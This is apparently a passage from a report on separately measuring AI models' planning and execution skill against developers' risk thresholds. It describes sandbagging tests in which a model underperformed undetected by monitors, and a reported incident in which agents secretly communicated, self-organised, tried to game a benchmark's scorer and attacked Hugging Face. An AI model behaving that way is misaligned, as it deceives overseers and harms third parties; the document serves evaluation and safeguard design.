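Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for its SQLite experiment, but Lin says the model was unusually sensitive to emphatic wording in the prompts and went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced. Cursor chose not to tune its prompts for one model and used GPT-5.5 instead. This case is weak evidence that a model with a long time horizon can plan poorly, because better prompts might have fixed the problem and the model was doing both the planning and the execution.

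The three rows are weak evidence that planning skill rises with time horizon. The intervals for the two Claude models overlap so much that Opus 4.5 might have the longer horizon. The results on splitting the roles also showed that the gain from adding executors doesn't measure planning skill. Even with perfect measurements, three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated skills one time in six.

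An assessor could get more data points by matching METR's horizons with SwarmBench's ranking of ten planners, or with the plan grades for 12 models in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. Either option would at least use the same planner test for every model. The result would still be imprecise, because models without a METR horizon would have to be left out. With six models and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. That range is consistent with one shared skill, but it also includes the correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 that unrelated skills would produce automatically.

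### A study that would settle it

A better study would run successive generations of models through all four tests on the same set of projects. The projects should range in length from a few hours to several hundred, and each model should get those it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. The evaluator would then fit a planning horizon, an execution horizon and a solo horizon for each model. The both-supplied test would show how much of any change came from integration.

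On the logistic curve used earlier, 100 independent runs spread around a model's horizon would estimate that horizon to within a factor of about 1.7 either way. Suppose the execution horizon grew 16-fold over three generations, which is four doublings, or a little over a year at the most recently reported rate. With 100 runs per test, the study could detect that planning had grown at a different rate only if the planning horizon had grown less than about 6-fold or more than about 44-fold. The runs should cover as many different projects as possible, since repeated attempts at one project tend to end the same way.

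Besides using the same executors for every generation of planner, the evaluator should spend equal effort adapting the scaffold to each model, because a scaffold designed for the newest model will make older ones look worse than they are. The evaluator should also run some projects with no adaptation. Newer models may have seen a published project during training, so the projects and their outcome tests should stay private. Developers withdraw old models, so the evaluator has to test each one while it is available and store the results of every run. At least one generation should include both a general model and one trained specifically for coding. They have similar release dates, so a difference between them can't come from general progress over time.

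Running four tests 100 times each on three generations of one developer's models would take 1,200 runs. If every run cost as much as Cursor's cheapest SQLite rebuild, the total would be about $1.6 million. At the price of its GPT-5.5 run, the total would be $12.7 million. Most of the projects would be smaller than SQLite, and a lower cap on subtask size can make even smaller projects hard to plan.

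A smaller first step would be to complete the grid of planner and executor pairings that Cursor only partly filled. An evaluator could take two general models and two coding models from the same period and pair each of the four as planner with each of the four as executor. At 20 runs per pairing, this takes 320 runs. Each model's average in each role would come from 80 runs, enough to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points between two models in the same role. If a coding model were clearly the better executor and a general model clearly the better planner, one general skill couldn't explain the result. If the ranking were the same in both roles, the question would remain open, because four models from one period can't show whether planning and execution are improving at the same rate.

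## Turning the test results into a judgement of risk

A planning score can affect a developer's safeguards only if it helps show whether the AI has reached a capability level that triggers them, and most of those levels describe what a whole system can do.

### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic sets its levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the threshold for AI research is compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not doubling researchers' productivity.

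The definition doesn't specify who does the planning. AI systems might run whole research projects, or they might speed up human-planned projects by doing the work. An earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Junior researchers mostly carry out work that senior researchers have planned, so a test that supplies the plan fits that threshold best. Doubling the progress of the whole field would probably require planning skill too, unless people could plan fast enough to keep many more AI executors busy.

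In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Separate planning and execution scores could replace some of those assessments. Anthropic has published tests of its models directing other agents, but the ones described earlier used search problems instead of research projects.

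OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The High threshold therefore mostly describes the ability to execute research, while Critical seems to require the ability to plan it too.

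For cybersecurity, one of the two routes to Critical requires the model to "devise and execute" new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. A model that could devise and direct such an operation, but needed a stronger model to carry it out, might not meet this definition even though the two models together would.

The framework also names long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. OpenAI treats this as a research category, meaning it studies the capability but hasn't set thresholds for it. The definition doesn't mention directing other agents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a later version may treat coordination differently.

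OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company applies the framework. It describes its five self-improvement evaluations as realistic end-to-end tasks:

- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken researchers hours to days
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- shortening the training of a small language model on one graphics processor
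- improving an existing model on a chosen benchmark within five hours
- entering 72 data-science competitions.

Astra scored 78% on the bugs, below the level OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. None of the five evaluations scores planning separately. The five-hour task involves planning, since the model has to choose its training data and method and decide what to do with interim results, but the score combines those choices with how well the model carries them out. With a single processor, the model also has little to delegate. OpenAI cautions that the small training task doesn't show that Astra could design and run training at the largest scale.

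OpenAI's cybersecurity tests came closer to testing a planner. Experts gave Astra a goal, the usual research tools and up to 64 subagents, and weren't allowed to contribute ideas or steer the work. Astra succeeded against a browser and an operating system, although its first success against the browser was on a version that lacked some protections. These were still end-to-end tests, so they don't show how much of the success came from directing the subagents.

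Outside evaluators have had little part in the self-improvement tests. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator. The Astra card again describes external evaluations for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

Legal requirements may not add a planning test either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, so OpenAI presumably uses the same evaluations for legal compliance as for its own risk decisions.

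METR's time horizons don't measure coordination between agents, but METR has examined it after an incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered seven questions, including whether different instances of a model had collaborated.

### Four combinations of planner and executor

With separate scores, an assessor can place a model in one of four groups:

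| Planner | Executor | What the model could do now | What to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Run a large project alone | Autonomous harm, and misuse by people with little expertise |
| Strong | Weak | Plan and direct a project that its own copies can't finish | Better executors, whether other models, tools or people |
| Weak | Strong | Finish the parts of a project that somebody else has planned | Misuse by a skilled person, or a stronger model that does the planning |
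| Weak | Weak | Little, unless it gets help in both roles | Later versions, and large groups of copies |

If a model plans well but was tested with weak executors, its reassuring end-to-end score can become outdated when better executors become available, even if the model itself doesn't change. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. For a strong planner, that argument would depend on executors that OpenAI doesn't control.

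Restricting what the planner can reach is a more direct safeguard. The restrictions could cover which other models it can call, how many agents it can start and whether it can pay people. Monitoring by the executors' provider would help less, because the provider sees only separate subtasks, each of which may look harmless.

A system with a weak planner and strong executors needs a person to direct it, so the main concern is misuse. The relevant safeguards in OpenAI's framework are refusals, monitoring of users and limits on who gets access. Use without malicious intent can matter too, because hundreds of researchers, each directing many executors, could speed up AI development a great deal.

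An execution score alone isn't enough to estimate the size of that speed-up. METR explains that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking results. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix.

"Strong" and "weak" are meaningful only relative to a project of a particular size, so the assessor should choose the project and the threshold before seeing any scores. A 50% success rate is convenient for measuring a horizon but too lenient a threshold for serious harm. If a project has a 10% chance of success and somebody can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. The true figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts tend to end the same way and a failed attempt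 may alert defenders. Even so, a threshold of 20% or lower would be easier to justify than one of 50%.

### An illustrative judgement

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards once a system can complete one in five software projects the size of the clinics' booking system, which involves 400 hours of work and 40 subtasks. The assessors run model M 100 times on each of the four tests.

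| Test | Successes in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 6 | 3–12% |
| Plan supplied | 9 | 5–16% |
| Executors supplied | 63 | 53–72% |
| Both supplied | 90 | 83–94% |

These scores give I = 0.90, D = 0.70 (interval 0.59 to 0.82) and E = 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.19). Model M is therefore a strong planner with weak executors. Multiplying the three factors predicts an end-to-end score of 6.3%, close to the 6% observed. But with so few successes, chance could make the two sides of the consistency check differ by a factor of about 2.7, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

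The assessors also want to know how close M would be to the threshold if somebody improved its executors. In the logs, M's executors complete 77% of subtasks on the first attempt. In a separate test with planted errors, M caught 32 of 40, so it would accept about one wrong result in five. If M keeps retrying until a result passes, about 94.4% of the accepted results are correct. The chance that all 40 accepted results are correct is then 0.944^40, or about 10%, which matches the measured E.

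The same calculation shows how different improvements would change the chance of completing the project. That chance is the executor-supplied score, 63%, multiplied by the chance that all 40 accepted results are correct. In the row with an expert's plan, it is the plan-supplied score instead.

| Change | Accepted results that are correct | All 40 correct | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10% | 6% |
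| An expert supplies the plan | 94.4% | 10% | 9% |
| A better checker accepts only one wrong result in 20 | 98.5% | 55% | 35% |
| Executors complete 95% of subtasks on the first attempt | 99.0% | 66% | 41% |
| Executors are fully reliable | 100% | 100% | 63% |

A better checker alone would take M well past the developer's line, with the same planner and the same executors. The assessors might write:

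Model M has not reached the threshold of completing one project in five. Working alone, it completed 6 of 100 software projects of about 400 hours, and its true success rate is probably between 3% and 12%. Planning is unlikely to be what limits M, since it completed 63 of 100 projects when reliable executors carried out its plans, but only 9 when it carried out an expert's plan itself. A user could obtain a better checker or better executors without the developer's help, and we estimate that M would then complete about a third of these projects. We calculated this estimate from a formula and have not tested it, and it is too high if subtasks that fail once usually fail again. We have low confidence that these rates apply to harmful projects, where other people may be trying to stop the work. We recommend that safeguards assume a competent planner, and that the developer test M before release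 with the strongest executors it can obtain. This judgement expires when any available combination of executor and checker gets 97% of ten-hour subtasks right.

The 97% comes from the developer's threshold of completing 20% of projects. To reach it, M needs all 40 accepted results to be correct in about 32% of projects, since 0.32 × 0.63 is about 0.20. Each result must then be correct 97.2% of the time. Assessors can check new executors against that figure without repeating the whole planning test.

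If the plan-supplied and executor-supplied scores were swapped, better executors would raise success only to 9%, and the developer would instead need to worry about people or models that could write M a good plan.

### How the scores can mislead

M scored 63% when supplied with a team of executors that never fail, which it doesn't have. An assessor who reports this score as the present risk would overstate that risk by a factor of ten. It is better to present the end-to-end score as the estimate for today, and the executor-supplied score as what M could do with such a team.

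63% may be too high even as an estimate of that future, because the supplied executors may repair bad plans. Suppose the assessors plant 20 errors in successful plans, and the executors fix four of them without saying so. If the executors also fix a fifth of M's own planning errors, then 0.70 = D + 0.2 × (1 − D), and D is about 0.63 rather than 0.70. With only 20 planted errors, the repair rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, so D could be as low as 0.48. Hired people may make the same repairs, though, so the lower figure isn't always the right one.

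A low planning score may understate the model's planning ability if the scaffold is poor. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Cursor's results on the SQLite project depended more on the scaffold than on the choice of models. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available scaffold and treats every result as a lower bound on what the model could do in use. An assessor should therefore try at least two scaffolds before reporting that a model plans badly, and state how much work went into adapting them.

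The model may also have planned badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in some evaluations and found that it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to evade detection in these tests, and it found no sign that Astra was generally less well behaved. Even so, the results mean that a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is only weak evidence that the model tried its best.

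Under OpenAI's framework, assessors can respond to sandbagging by finding a way to overcome it or by using a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. The simplest upper bound for a planning test is to assume that the plan is always sound (D = 1), so that the plan-supplied score replaces the end-to-end score. For model M this raises the estimate from 6% to 9%, which does not change the decision. For a weak planner with strong executors, it could change the judgement from "needs a human to direct it" to "can run the project alone". Assessors should therefore demand the most evidence of honest effort for that combination, because a deliberately bad plan would hide the most capability there.

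Assessors can get such evidence by telling a copy of the model to plan badly without being caught, then seeing whether the judges can pick out its plans. If the judges can't, an ordinary low score doesn't rule out sandbagging. Assessors can also compare the model's plans in the test with those it writes for users during ordinary work.

### Agents that organise without an appointed planner

The planning test assumes a single appointed planner. In July 2026 a large group of agents coordinated without one. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, intending each to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

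Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They were looking for a general way to get a pass from the scoring program anyway, and METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how that program worked.

About ten hours after the agents' message board opened, a new agent joined and made itself a coordinator. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything. It then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its share of the assignments fell as other agents took on the same role.

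The group did several things that the D × E × I model assigns to a planner. The coordinator split the problem into three main approaches and gave each to different agents. It appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work, putting it on hold and vetoing changes to shared tools. However, they duplicated effort and occasionally came into conflict.

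METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a very long run. But the agents didn't find a general way to fool the scoring program in the period METR studied, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its estimates also rely on AI models that classified the messages, and METR describes those models as often unreliable.

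The executor-supplied test would miss this behaviour because the executors' contract rules most of it out. The test also measures the average performance of one planner, while a large group needs only a few good coordinators. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of becoming a competent coordinator, a group of 100 copies would have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a group of 1,200 would almost certainly produce one. Copies of one model are not really independent, but a low average score is still weak reassurance about a thousand copies running at once.

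Carlini's and Cursor's projects showed that groups of agents don't always do well without a planner. In the July incident, by contrast, some agents took charge, and most of the group had the same problem to solve.

Assessors could test for this directly with a harmless project in a sealed environment:

1. Give each of, say, 50 copies its own task and a shared notebook, without asking them to cooperate.
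2. Make a few of the tasks impossible, since impossible tasks were what brought the agents together in July.
3. Run another 50 copies with the same tasks and the same total budget, but no notebook.
4. Run a third group with the notebook and an appointed planner.
5. Compare how many tasks each group completes, and record whether any copy starts assigning work and whether others accept it.

If the group with the notebook does much better than the isolated copies, then copies of the model can organise themselves, regardless of the model's planner score. If copies start assigning work but the group completes no more tasks, developers still have a reason to monitor communication between agents.

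### When to test again

A judgement about planning depends on executors, scaffolds and training that can all change. Some changes require repeating only part of the assessment:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model from any developer, or a better checker, gets more of the capped subtasks right | The subtask check, then the planning test with the new executors if they pass the expiry figure |
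| The developer lets the model start more agents, keep longer records or use new tools | The end-to-end and executor-supplied tests |
| The developer trains the model to delegate, lets users fine-tune it or releases its weights | All four tests |
| A small update brings an unexpectedly large gain | All four tests |
| End-to-end success exceeds the prediction by more than chance allows | All four tests, starting with a search for faults in the supplied plan or executors |
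| Agents in testing or use start sharing work without instructions | The group test, before any further large runs |

OpenAI's framework covers several of these events. It calls for a new assessment of agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains, and deployment changes that make the existing report no longer applicable, such as fine-tuning, released weights or significant new features. All of these are changes to OpenAI's own products. The framework also provides for monitoring new elicitation techniques, but a better executor from another company could still go unnoticed unless an assessor specifically watches for one.

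Regular retesting is a useful safeguard, but the interval is hard to choose. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. For model M, six months would probably be too long. With the same checker, M would cross the developer's line once its executors completed about 87% of ten-hour subtasks on the first attempt, up from 77%. On the logistic curve used earlier, their time horizon would have to rise from about 40 hours to about 94. At the most recently reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take a little over four months.
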